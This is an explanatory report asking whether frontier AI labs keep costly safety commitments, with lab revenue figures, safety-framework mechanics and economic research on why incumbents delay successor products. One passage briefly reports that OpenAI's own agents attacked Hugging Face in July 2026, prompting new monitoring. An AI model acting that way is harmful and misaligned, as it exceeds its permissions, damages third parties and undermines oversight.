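# Do frontier AI labs keep safety commitments that conflict with their main revenue products?

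## What have the labs promised, and what do they sell?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best known outside China are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each has made public promises, called safety commitments, about how it will test its models, what safeguards it will build, what it will disclose, and under what conditions it will train or release new models. Most of these promises are voluntary. The labs earn their money, or hope to, from the same models, so keeping a promise to delay or restrict one can mean forgoing income.

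The companies acknowledge this conflict. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main statement on catastrophic risk, concedes that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it also warned investors that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

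### What the labs sell

OpenAI's best-known product is the chatbot ChatGPT. About 100 million people pay for it, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI also sells advertising on ChatGPT, along with coding agents and other tools for businesses, and business customers now bring in more than half of its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had about $10 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $10.9 billion. It has not published the revenue figure. Bloomberg attributed the figure to an unnamed person in a story that The Straits Times ran as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), but *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes it to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

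The larger figures in circulation are for annualised revenue, which projects the current pace of sales over twelve months. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI has since revised down an earlier figure of about $70 billion. Blake reports that this was partly because of a different accounting treatment.

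Anthropic sells its Claude models mainly to businesses, through paid developer access and its own applications, the most popular of which is a coding tool. Its filing with the US securities regulator shows third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.59 billion for all of 2025. The net loss of $104 billion over those nine months mostly reflects changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and derivatives. US rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing but allow unaudited interim ones, so the 2025 figure is more reliable than the 2026 figures. All of them are more reliable than OpenAI's, because a company is legally liable for what it tells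 investors in a registration statement. The Straits Times cautions that the two labs have counted revenue differently in the past, so Anthropic's $17 billion and OpenAI's $10 billion are only roughly comparable.

xAI belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, a listed company, and makes the Grok models. SpaceX reported AI revenue of $7.6 billion for the third quarter, but most of it came from renting out data-centre capacity to other developers, Anthropic and Google among them, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. The same segment includes Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX bought in August, as noted in The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*. Grok is therefore not the main source of that income, and a promise to hold Grok back would put only a small part of it at risk.

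Google DeepMind is the AI lab of Alphabet, which builds DeepMind's Gemini models into its search engine and sells them through subscriptions and its cloud business. Meta puts its models into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Both companies publish audited annual accounts, but they earn most of their revenue from advertising, and the revenue from a particular model is hard to separate from the rest. The conflict between safety promises and model sales is therefore sharpest at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no older business to support them.

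### Four kinds of commitment

The labs' most discussed promises are launch conditions, requirements that a lab must meet before it releases a model. Labs usually set these out in a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

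Labs also promise staff or computing power. Anthropic commits to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, a named member of staff whose duties include making sure that the policy gets sufficient resources. It also says it will fund "moonshot" research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers, but gives no sum. Promises of computing power can be expensive, because a lab cannot sell the computing power it uses to monitor its own models. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (the breach was an attack on another company by OpenAI's own agents in July 2026).

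Promises to disclose cost labs less revenue, because publishing seldom loses a sale directly. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for releasing a model with each major deployment. Labs typically do this in a system card, the report on tests and risks that accompanies a model. But a lab in a hurry to launch has a reason to publish late or with little detail.

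Finally, labs limit what customers may do with a model. Anthropic has refused to remove certain guardrails for the US Department of Defense, saying its models could be used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Hindustan Times (2026) reported. Unlike the other kinds of commitment, a limit on use can require a lab to turn away a specific customer who is ready to pay.

Promises also differ greatly in how firm they are, which these categories don't reflect. Anthropic describes the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a companion document to its policy, as public goals, not hard commitments. In September 2026 OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). But it called full safety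 cases, the most rigorous form of such documentation, an aspiration. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety, and not to give in to business pressure (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This is a strong statement of intent, but outsiders can check a commitment only if it states a trigger and an action. Amodei named no threshold or deadline, so nobody outside the company could show that he had broken his promise.

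### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's framework has both. In the April 2025 version, the company picks three fields in which a model could plausibly cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research itself. It sets two thresholds for each field. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

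Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. It tests a version that almost never refuses requests and has the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get the model to do. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since people may later find better ways to use the model. Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders. The panel decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a deeper study, for instance by outside experts.

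If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the remaining risk. Safeguards must be in place before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. The 2025 text also commits OpenAI to halting development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. The panel can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or call for stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

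On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Path to Astra*, that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. So OpenAI has applied its rules in practice, but they leave it a lot of discretion. Executives who also answer for sales judge whether safeguards "sufficiently" reduce a risk. OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, finds that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

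Anthropic's current policy relies less on fixed requirements. It still names capability thresholds, but at each one it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not lead to catastrophe, and Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own risk assessment is good enough. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), must also approve. Nobody can specify the right test for a model that does not exist yet, which is a sensible reason for this design. But outsiders will find it harder to show that the company has breached its policy, because whether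 an argument is weak is more open to dispute than whether a requirement was missed.

### Two ways for safety and revenue to collide

A safety commitment sometimes delays a successor, a new product that would take over an established product's customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slow releases. The lab gives up income it has not yet earned, while its existing models stay on sale. Nobody can observe the customers the delayed model would have attracted. The lab may also have another product to launch. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for high-volume office tasks, according to PYMNTS.

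At other times a commitment leads a lab to restrict or withdraw a product already on sale. In June 2026 Anthropic abruptly suspended access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Hindustan Times reported that the company restored them in early July after reworking their safeguards. In such cases the revenue stops at once, and businesses that have built software on the model have to find a replacement quickly. Anthropic's refusal to the Department of Defense is another example.

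A lab that delays a launch worries mostly that a rival will launch first, while a lab that withdraws a product has to worry about its existing customers. Because labs replace their models within months, even a short delay can use up a good part of a model's time on the market. A company could easily be good at one kind of restraint and bad at the other, so evidence about delays is not enough on its own to support conclusions about withdrawals.

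### Judging whether a lab kept its word

A commitment can get one of four verdicts. A lab has kept it if the condition applied, complying meant giving something up, and the lab complied. The lab has amended it if it formally rewrote the promise before the condition applied, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to hold back regardless of what competitors were doing. The lab has broken it if it acted against wording that was still in force. The commitment is untested if the lab
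 gave up nothing by complying.

That last category is larger than it looks. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards at all, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI had complied with its launch condition, but any company would have, because by OpenAI's own account the condition had never stood in the way of a product.

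Amendments are the hardest to judge because their timing matters so much. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level, but also said it expected to update the document before any model got that far. In August 2026, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra had neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This could be the update OpenAI had announced, or the company could be loosening its limit just as its model reached it. The date alone can't settle this, so one has to compare the old and new wording and ask whether both would have allowed the release. If only the new wording permits it, the lab has technically amended its commitment but has come close to breaking it in substance.

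We focus on promises that cost money to keep because whether a lab keeps them is better evidence of its sincerity. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to mean its promises or not. If a promise is free to keep, sincere and insincere labs will both keep it, and the observer learns nothing. Now suppose, for illustration, that keeping it would cost a billion dollars, and that a sincere lab would do so 90% of the time and an insincere lab 30%. If the lab keeps the promise, the odds are three to one that it is sincere, and if it breaks the promise, they are seven to one that it is insincere. A single case tells us more when sincere and insincere labs differ more in how likely they are to keep the promise.

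Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter and OpenAI nearly $0.8 billion, so a lab that shut off everything for a week would lose roughly that much. Actual suspensions cost less because customers can often switch to another model from the same company. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% from the second quarter to the third, even though Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended around the start of the third, which suggests that the suspension cost little compared with the growth in demand.

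A lab can present a delay as a sacrifice when the model was late for some other reason, such as a shortage of computing power. It may also withdraw a product because a government insists on it, which loses sales but does not show that the lab's own promise affected the decision. Showing that a lab gave up revenue to keep a commitment requires evidence of what it would otherwise have done, such as a launch date it had already set or a contract it was about to sign.

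## Why would a firm with a profitable product hold back its successor?

Companies sometimes delay new products for purely commercial reasons, and a lab that holds back a model may have such reasons too. Economists have studied these reasons since the 1960s, usually by asking whether an incumbent, a firm that already profits from an established product, has more or less reason than a newcomer to launch the successor. Their answers conflict, mainly because they make different assumptions about what rivals can do.

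In an example with invented numbers, an incumbent makes a profit of 100 a year from its old product and would make 130 by selling the successor instead. If a newcomer launches the successor first and the incumbent keeps selling the old product, competition cuts the incumbent's profit to 40 and the newcomer makes 60. These figures exclude the cost of developing the successor, and for now only one firm can have it.

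| What happens | Incumbent earns | Newcomer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody launches the successor | 100 | 0 |
| The incumbent launches it | 130 | 0 |
| The newcomer launches it | 40 | 60 |

### The replacement effect

If the incumbent expects no newcomer, it gains only 30 by launching the successor, because 100 of the 130 the successor brings in replaces profit it was already making. A newcomer has no existing profit to lose, so it would gain the full 60 it could earn from the same product. If development costs the equivalent of 50 a year, only the newcomer would pay for it.

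When a firm's new product takes sales from its existing one, the lost sales are called cannibalisation. The prospect of losing them weakens the firm's incentive to innovate, which is called the replacement effect. The economist Richard Gilbert (2006) credits the second term to Jean Tirole in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, but the argument is older. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Kenneth Arrow (1962) argued that a free market would not spend enough on invention. As part of that argument, he compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an outsider who licenses it to competing firms.

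Arrow considers an invention that cuts the cost of making one unit of a product from *c* to *c′*. If it raises a monopolist's profit from *P* to *P′*, it is worth *P′ − P* to the monopolist. If the saving is so large that even a monopolist using the new method would charge less than *c*, an outside inventor can set a royalty that brings in all of *P′*. The monopolist therefore gains less from the invention than the outsider does, by *P*, the profit it already had. Arrow calls existing monopoly power "a strong disincentive to further innovation".

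When the savings are smaller, the outsider cannot charge a royalty above *c − c′*, because firms could go back to the old method. But it collects that royalty on everything a competitive industry sells, which is more than a monopolist would sell, so it still has more to gain than the monopolist.

The replacement effect can be weaker when the successor is an entirely new product, because the incumbent can keep selling the old one beside it, charging more to the customers who most want the new version and still serving the rest. If selling both products earned 170 in the example, the incumbent would gain 70 even with no threat from a rival, more than the newcomer's 60. *Product Innovation Incentives* analyses this kind of market and finds that a monopolist selling both products has more reason to innovate than a newcomer competing against the old one if and only if the new product is the better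 of the two. The case for the replacement effect is stronger when the successor makes the old product obsolete, since the incumbent then gains nothing from selling both.

### When a rival can launch first

Arrow explicitly assumed that only the monopolist could invent. He wrote that a temporary monopoly open to newcomers with their own innovations should count as closer to competition. His result therefore does not cover an incumbent that expects someone else to launch the successor if it waits.

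In 1982 Gilbert and David Newbery took up that case. In their model, as Gilbert later summarised it, an incumbent and a newcomer compete for a patent on the successor, and whoever spends more gets it. The incumbent can no longer count on its 100. It gets 130 if it wins the patent but only 40 if it stays out and the newcomer wins, so winning is worth 90. The newcomer will spend at most 60, so the incumbent can afford to outbid it, even though the successor would add only 30 to its present profit. This is the pre-emption motive, an incumbent's incentive to launch first so that a rival does not. Economists also call it the efficiency effect.

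The general condition is short. Write *M* for the incumbent's profit if it has the successor, *D₁* for its profit if the newcomer has it, and *D₂* for the newcomer's own profit. The incumbent outbids the newcomer when *M − D₁ > D₂*, which is the same as *M > D₁ + D₂*. One firm controlling the whole market must earn more than two firms competing in it earn together. In the example, 130 exceeds 40 plus 60. (The total of 100 equals the old product's profit by coincidence. That profit, which drives Arrow's result, appears nowhere in the condition.)

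Gilbert had already made the argument in a chapter of *Strategy, Predation, and Antitrust Analysis*, edited by Salop (1981). In his version, the incumbent gains 50 without a threat and 80 with one, while the rival would gain 70. He considered the condition a reasonable presumption in most circumstances, because competition usually lowers prices and total profit.

Development costs determine whether the threat matters. If the successor costs less than 30 a year to develop, the incumbent will launch it with or without a rival. If it costs more than 60, the newcomer will not develop it, so the incumbent can wait. The incumbent launches because of the newcomer only if the cost is between 30 and 60. Ignoring development costs, a promise to hold back costs the incumbent 30 a year if nobody else can launch, and 90 a year if somebody certainly will.

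All this depends on the launch keeping the newcomer out. Gilbert conceded in his 1981 chapter that patents seldom do this. Competitors can usually design around a patent, as toaster makers do, and he thought that where many such designs are possible, pre-emption is about as effective as "holding back a flood with a sieve". Suppose a rival enters with its own version even after the incumbent has launched, and the incumbent earns 70 instead of 130. That is only 30 more than the 40 it would have earned with the old product, which doesn't cover the development cost of 50. An incumbent that cannot keep rivals out may therefore be as slow to launch a successor as one that has no rivals.

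Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, identified another unstated assumption, that firms cannot sell the patent afterwards. If the newcomer wins, the successor is worth 60 to the newcomer and 90 to the incumbent, so both would profit from a sale at 75. The incumbent can therefore let others invent the successor and then buy the patent. Salant concludes that when such sales are possible, newcomers who are better at developing the technology always win the race. Gilbert had discussed such sales in 1981 and thought they left some room for pre-emption, since bargaining is costly and a newcomer cannot expect to get the full 90.

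An incumbent that invents or buys the successor may still decide not to sell it. Suppose that bringing the patented product to market would cost another 40 a year but add only 30 to the incumbent's profit before that cost. The incumbent would not launch it. A newcomer with the patent would have launched, because it would have earned 20 after paying the same cost. Owning the patent was therefore still worthwhile for the incumbent, since it kept its profit at 100 instead of 40. Gilbert discusses these "sleeping patents" in Salop's volume, though he notes that most unused patents are simply not worth developing. A firm can thus race to develop a successor and then hold it back, and an outsider who looked only at its research spending would think it was eager to launch.

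### When nobody knows who will be first

Jennifer Reinganum objected that research does not work like an auction. In the model she published in 1983, spending more improves a firm's chance of finding the successor at any moment but never guarantees it. Until one firm succeeds, the incumbent keeps collecting 100 and the newcomer collects nothing, so the incumbent has less reason to hurry. Gilbert and Newbery had argued informally that their result would survive this kind of uncertainty. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, concluded instead that the incumbent invests less than the newcomer and so patents the successor less than half the time.

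A one-off version of the choice, much simpler than her model, shows why uncertainty matters. Let *p* be the probability that the newcomer launches if the incumbent waits. If the incumbent waits, it gets 40 with probability *p* and 100 otherwise, an average of 100 − 60*p*. If it launches, it gets 130, so its average gain from launching is 30 + 60*p*. This equals Arrow's 30 when *p* is zero and Gilbert and Newbery's 90 when *p* is one, and it exceeds the newcomer's gain of 60 when *p* is above one half. An incumbent that puts the chance of a rival launch at one in four gains an average of 45 by launching, so it would not pay a development cost of 50 that the newcomer would pay.

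In this example, the incumbent's decision depends on how likely it thinks another firm is to launch. Managers have to guess at that probability, so two incumbents with identical products and profits could reasonably make opposite choices.

The incumbent's incentive to launch also depends on how far the successor displaces the old product. Economists call an innovation drastic if a newcomer who has it can price as though the old product did not exist. If, in the example, a newcomer with the successor would instead earn 130 and leave the incumbent with nothing, launching is worth 130 to the newcomer and 30 + 100*p* to the incumbent. These values are equal only if the newcomer is certain to launch when the incumbent doesn't (*p* = 1). Otherwise the incumbent has less to gain. An incumbent is therefore most likely to be beaten to launch when the successor would do the most damage to its old product.

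Reinganum's 1983 result covers drastic innovations and, as Gilbert points out, only some of the others. In the original example, the old product survives alongside its successor, so her result may not apply. Gilbert says it is easy to construct plausible cases of this sort in which the incumbent invests more than twice as fast as a potential entrant. He is defending his own theorem, but her model does not rule out his point that the answer depends on how closely the old product can substitute for the new one.

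In Reinganum's model, firms also never build up a lead, because past research does not improve their present chances. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* observes that no firm can pre-empt another in such a contest. Where experience does count, a leader can get so far ahead that its rivals give up. Gilbert compares the leader to the front boat in a sailing race, which only has to keep the others from overtaking. A firm in that position could postpone a launch and lose little, whatever it earns from its old product. But in some later models, the leader relies on its accumulated knowledge while a follower spends more and catches up.

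### Successors that nobody decides to hold back

In all of these models, the incumbent knows what the successor is worth and works out whether to launch it. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, thought that companies often never make this calculation. For *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he assembled data on every hard disk drive that any company introduced between 1975 and 1994. He found that leading firms could usually keep up with the technology, although he had expected to find that they failed because they couldn't.

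Seagate is his clearest case. It sold 5.25-inch drives to makers of desktop computers, and in early 1985 it showed these customers prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive. They showed little interest because they wanted 40 to 60 megabytes for their next machines, and the smaller drive held only 20 and cost more per megabyte. The programme manager lowered his sales forecast, and the executives cancelled the project because the same engineers could bring in more revenue by working on new 5.25-inch drives. Conner Peripherals, a start-up, sold 3.5-inch drives mainly for portable computers, whose makers cared more about weight and ruggedness, and took in $113 million in its first year. By the time Seagate began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1988, the industry had sold nearly $750 million of them.

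This could have happened at Seagate without anyone trying to protect the old product. Companies give money and engineers to the projects with the best sales forecasts and margins, and they base those forecasts largely on what existing customers tell them. In the worked example, the forecast might be 20 for the successor and 35 for an improved version of the old product, so the improved version gets the money and the 130 never appears in anyone's budget. A newcomer's launch doesn't change the comparison, because the newcomer sells to different people at first. The incumbent's customers leave only later, once the new product has improved enough to suit them. If Christensen is right, urging managers to be bolder will do little good, though a separate team with its own budget might help.

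Christensen calls a technology sustaining if it gives existing customers more of what they want, and disruptive if it gives them less and appeals mainly to other markets. Established disk drive firms led in every sustaining change he studied, however difficult, including thin-film recording heads, which IBM and its main rivals each spent more than $100 million developing. Newcomers led in the disruptive drives, though these were usually simple assemblies of standard parts.

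The 2.5-inch drive was also smaller and held less than its predecessor, but the laptop makers who already bought 3.5-inch drives wanted the smaller size. Conner, by then an established firm, announced a 2.5-inch drive in early 1990 and had 95% of the market by the end of the year. Its speed is evidence against the idea that established firms found small drives hard to make or simply disliked change.

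Christensen considers cannibalisation and mostly rejects it as an explanation. The first small drives went into portable computers, so they would have taken few sales from Seagate's desktop drives. He argues that firms made their fear of cannibalisation come true by waiting until rivals attacked the desktop market. This argument is persuasive for the first year or two but weaker over a longer period, because a far-sighted executive in 1985 could have foreseen that small drives would eventually reach desktops and decided not to hurry them along. Some of his evidence about motives also comes from interviews with industry executives, who may prefer to explain a missed opportunity by saying that their customers misled them.

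### How to tell the explanations apart

A late launch is consistent with nearly all of these accounts, so a list of late launches can't show which one is right. The accounts differ on which successors should be late. In the replacement effect, delay depends on how much profit the successor would take from the old product, while in Christensen's account it depends on whether existing customers are asking for the successor.

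| Type of successor | Replacement effect, with no rival in sight | Christensen |
|---|---|---|
| Existing customers want it, and it would take sales from the old product | Slow | Fast |
| Existing customers do not want it, and it would sell mostly to new ones | Fast | Slow |

This comparison is fair only if the researcher classifies each successor before learning who won. In hindsight, almost any product that displaced an incumbent can look like one the incumbent's customers had not wanted.

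Whether the successor is ready when a rival appears also helps show why the firm held it back. A firm that has been protecting its old product may have a finished successor that it can release within weeks of a competitor's announcement. In the worked example, the firm would launch at this point because the announcement pushes *p* towards one and the gain from launching rises from 30 to 90. A firm that gave its successor too few resources has nothing to release and needs time to hire people and build it. Seagate, for example, shipped its first 3.5-inch drive about three years after showing the prototypes.

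Internal documents can help show why a firm held back a successor. A memo that subtracts lost sales of the old product from the successor's forecast is good evidence of the replacement effect. A low forecast on its own is ambiguous, because it could be an honest report of what customers said or a pretext for stopping a product that threatens the current one. It could also be unintentionally biased. At Seagate the opposition came mainly from the marketing department and the executives, and people whose results depend on the current product may underestimate its replacement without intending to.

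Where documents are missing, economists can try to separate the motives statistically. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, did this for the industry Christensen studied. He used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between old and new drives, inferred the cost of launching from when firms launched, and simulated what would have happened if firms had ignored cannibalisation or pre-emption. He argues that much of what researchers had taken for organisational inertia could be cannibalisation. But his model assumes that firms look ahead and form accurate expectations about their market, which Christensen doubted. An incumbent that never noticed the successor's value could look as if it had weighed that value and decided to wait in estimates like these.

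## What do incumbents do in practice?

Incumbents tend to launch successor products later than newcomers, at least in hard disk drives, the industry Christensen studied and the one where economists have measured the delay most closely. Igami (2017) concludes that cannibalisation explains at least 57% of the gap between incumbents and newcomers there. The evidence from other industries is more mixed, and most of it concerns firms launching new products rather than firms that stopped selling a profitable old one.

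### The disk drive makers

Igami built his data from DISK/TREND Reports, an annual trade publication that covered the world's disk drive makers, including firms that had announced a drive but not yet shipped one. Across five generations of drive, only about half of the incumbents moved to the next generation, and those that did were roughly two years behind the newcomers. His main analysis covers the transition from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Both sizes went into desktop computers, so they competed for the same buyers. The sample has 259 observations, each for one firm in one year.

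From prices and shipments he worked out what a firm would earn with the old drive, the new one or both, for any number of competitors. He then modelled a decision that each firm makes every year. A firm selling only the old drive can leave the industry, carry on, or pay a one-off cost to add the new drive. Leaving aside exit and random differences between firms, it adds the new drive when

*β(V_both − V_old) > κ*

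Here *V_both* is the future profit the firm expects if it sells both drives, *V_old* is the future profit it expects if it sells only the old one, and *κ* is the cost of launching. The discount factor *β*, which Igami set at 0.88, reflects the lower value of profits that arrive later.

Cannibalisation reduces the left-hand side, and pre-emption increases it. The cost *κ* can differ between incumbents and newcomers, and Igami chose the values that best matched the model's launches to the real ones.

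He then removed each of the three forces in turn and simulated the industry's history again. To remove cannibalisation, he split every incumbent into two independent companies, one making old drives and the other free to launch new ones. To remove pre-emption, he had firms assume they could not influence their rivals' launches. Finally, he gave incumbents and newcomers the same launch cost. The table shows the results from his 2013 draft. The gap is the share of newcomers that had launched the new drive minus the share of incumbents that had, averaged over the first half of the period.

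| Simulation | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All three forces present | 10.3 |
| No cannibalisation | 5.3 |
| No pre-emption | 16.5 |
| Same launch cost for everyone | 51.7 |

In the draft, cannibalisation therefore accounts for about half of the gap, somewhat less than in the published version. Without pre-emption, incumbents would have been about 59% further behind, a slightly larger change than removing cannibalisation produced. So the same firms had both of the motives that economists had argued over at the same time.

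In the draft's estimates, an incumbent's chance of launching the new 3.5-inch drive rose to 37% a year around 1988, just before demand took off, and then fell to 1%. By then a dozen firms were selling 3.5-inch drives, and entering the market would not have been profitable. An incumbent that missed those years by accident would probably never have launched, and an outsider might have wrongly concluded that it was protecting its old product.

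Igami's case against organisational inertia is weaker than his case for cannibalisation. He estimates a launch cost of 1.99 for incumbents and 4.60 for newcomers, on the model's own scale, and infers that an inability to innovate did not hold incumbents back. But a newcomer's cost includes setting up in the industry as well as developing the drive, and it could recover 4.00 by selling up if it later left. On that reading, innovation itself cost newcomers only 0.60, well below the incumbents' 1.99. Igami acknowledges this and says that newcomers may have been better at innovation itself.

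There are other reasons not to treat 57% as precise. The draft gives no standard errors for the launch costs, because the statistical method did not produce usable ones. The simulation that splits each incumbent in two also adds competitors to the market, so it changes more than the incumbents' fear of losing sales. The main estimates come from one product transition with about a dozen incumbents. The direction of the result seems much more secure than its size.

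One of the draft's policy simulations bears on Gilbert's point that pre-emption works only if launching keeps rivals out. Igami supposed that the law let only the first firms to launch sell the new drive, and that everyone knew this in advance. In this simulation, seven of the 11 incumbents launched immediately, in 1981. Without the rule, the number of incumbents selling the new drive in the model takes years to reach its peak of about five. This is only a simulated result, but it suggests that the same managers would have behaved very differently if being first had given them lasting protection.

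### Radical products from established firms

Disk drives may be unusual. Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis's *The Incumbent's Curse?* (2000) traced the origins of 64 radical innovations in consumer durables and office products to test a common assumption, based on a few famous cases, that such products come mainly from small outsiders. Small outsiders did introduce most of them before the Second World War, but large firms and incumbents introduced the majority after it.

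This is strong evidence against a general rule that incumbents don't produce successors, but it is compatible with Igami's findings, because an incumbent could be first to market with a product it had kept in the laboratory for five years. Counting who launched first doesn't show how long the firm waited, or whether it would have launched sooner without an older product to protect.

In an earlier study, *Organizing for Radical Product Innovation* (1998), Chandy and Tellis surveyed managers in three high-technology industries to find out why some firms are much better at radical innovation than others. They asked about each firm's record of radical innovation and its willingness to cannibalise, meaning its readiness to reduce the value of its own past investments. Willingness to cannibalise predicted radical innovation better than firm size did. Firms that paid more attention to future customers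 than to current ones were more willing to cannibalise.

A manager whose unit has just launched a successful successor product will probably remember the unit as having been willing all along. The survey is therefore better evidence that incumbents differ widely from one another than that a change of attitude would make a slow firm fast.

A firm may keep improving its products even without rivals. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon modeled the competition between Intel and its smaller rival AMD, and estimated that computer processors would have improved 4.2% faster if AMD had not existed. Consumers would still have been worse off by $12 billion a year, because Intel would have charged more.

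This is because processors last for years. Once most people own a computer, Intel can sell them another chip only if it is noticeably better, so its old products compete with its new ones whether or not it has a rival. Without AMD, Intel would also have kept more of the profit from each improvement. A firm that charges a monthly subscription does not face the same pressure, because its customers keep paying for the old product until they leave.

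### Buying the successor in order to stop it

Salant objected to the theory of pre-emption because an incumbent can let someone else invent the successor and then buy it. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma (2021) looked through the development histories of more than 16,000 drug projects for cases in which drug companies did this and then shut the project down.

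Most experimental drugs fail, so a company ending a project after buying it proves little about whether it was protecting its existing sales. "Killer Acquisitions" therefore compares acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's existing drugs with those that didn't. A project overlapped if it treated the same condition in the same way as a drug the buyer already had, and so would have taken sales from it. Buyers were less likely to continue developing the overlapping projects. If they were just bad at running acquired projects, both groups should have fared equally badly. The difference was larger when the buyer faced little competition and when its existing drug had many years of patent protection left, which is when it had the most profit to lose.

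Cunningham and her co-authors estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were of this kind. They found that such deals were disproportionately common just below the size at which companies had to notify the US competition authorities. This makes an innocent explanation harder to believe, since a company that only wanted to avoid duplicating its own research would have no particular reason to stay under the threshold.

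The estimate is low enough to rule out that drug companies routinely buy rivals to shut down their projects. But it counts only projects that a company bought from someone else, so it misses cases where a company shelves a successor it developed itself. Patients in the United States have accused Gilead of delaying one of its own HIV drugs in roughly this way.

### Does Christensen's account hold up?

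Christensen thought that incumbents miss successors because they listen to their existing customers, and he supported this with dozens of examples outside the disk drive industry. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked 77 of these examples, from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review). They interviewed or surveyed at least one expert on each case, promised anonymity, and did not mention disruption until the end to avoid steering the answers.

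They broke the theory into four elements and asked whether each was present. The experts doubted the following:

| Element of the theory | Cases in which experts doubted it |
|---|---|
| The incumbents had been steadily improving their product | 24 (31%) |
| The product had become better than customers needed | 60 (78%) |
| The incumbents were able to respond to the newcomer | 30 (39%) |
| The incumbents floundered as a result | 29 (38%) |

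Only seven of the 77 cases (9%) had all four elements. This is damaging, especially because Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor chose the cases as illustrations, so a random sample would presumably fit even worse.

The headline figure of 9% somewhat exaggerates the problem. One of the four elements, that products had outgrown their customers' needs, fails in 60 of the 77 cases, so at most 17 could have passed whatever the experts thought about the other three. That element isn't essential to whether incumbents hold back successors. The most relevant finding is that in 30 cases the incumbents could not have responded anyway. For instance, the US bar association limited how much teaching law schools could do online, and regulation prevented US airlines from competing on price until 1978. In such cases, we can't infer from a slow response whether the incumbent was willing to respond.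 In the other 47 cases, still a majority, the experts did not dispute that the incumbents had the means to respond.

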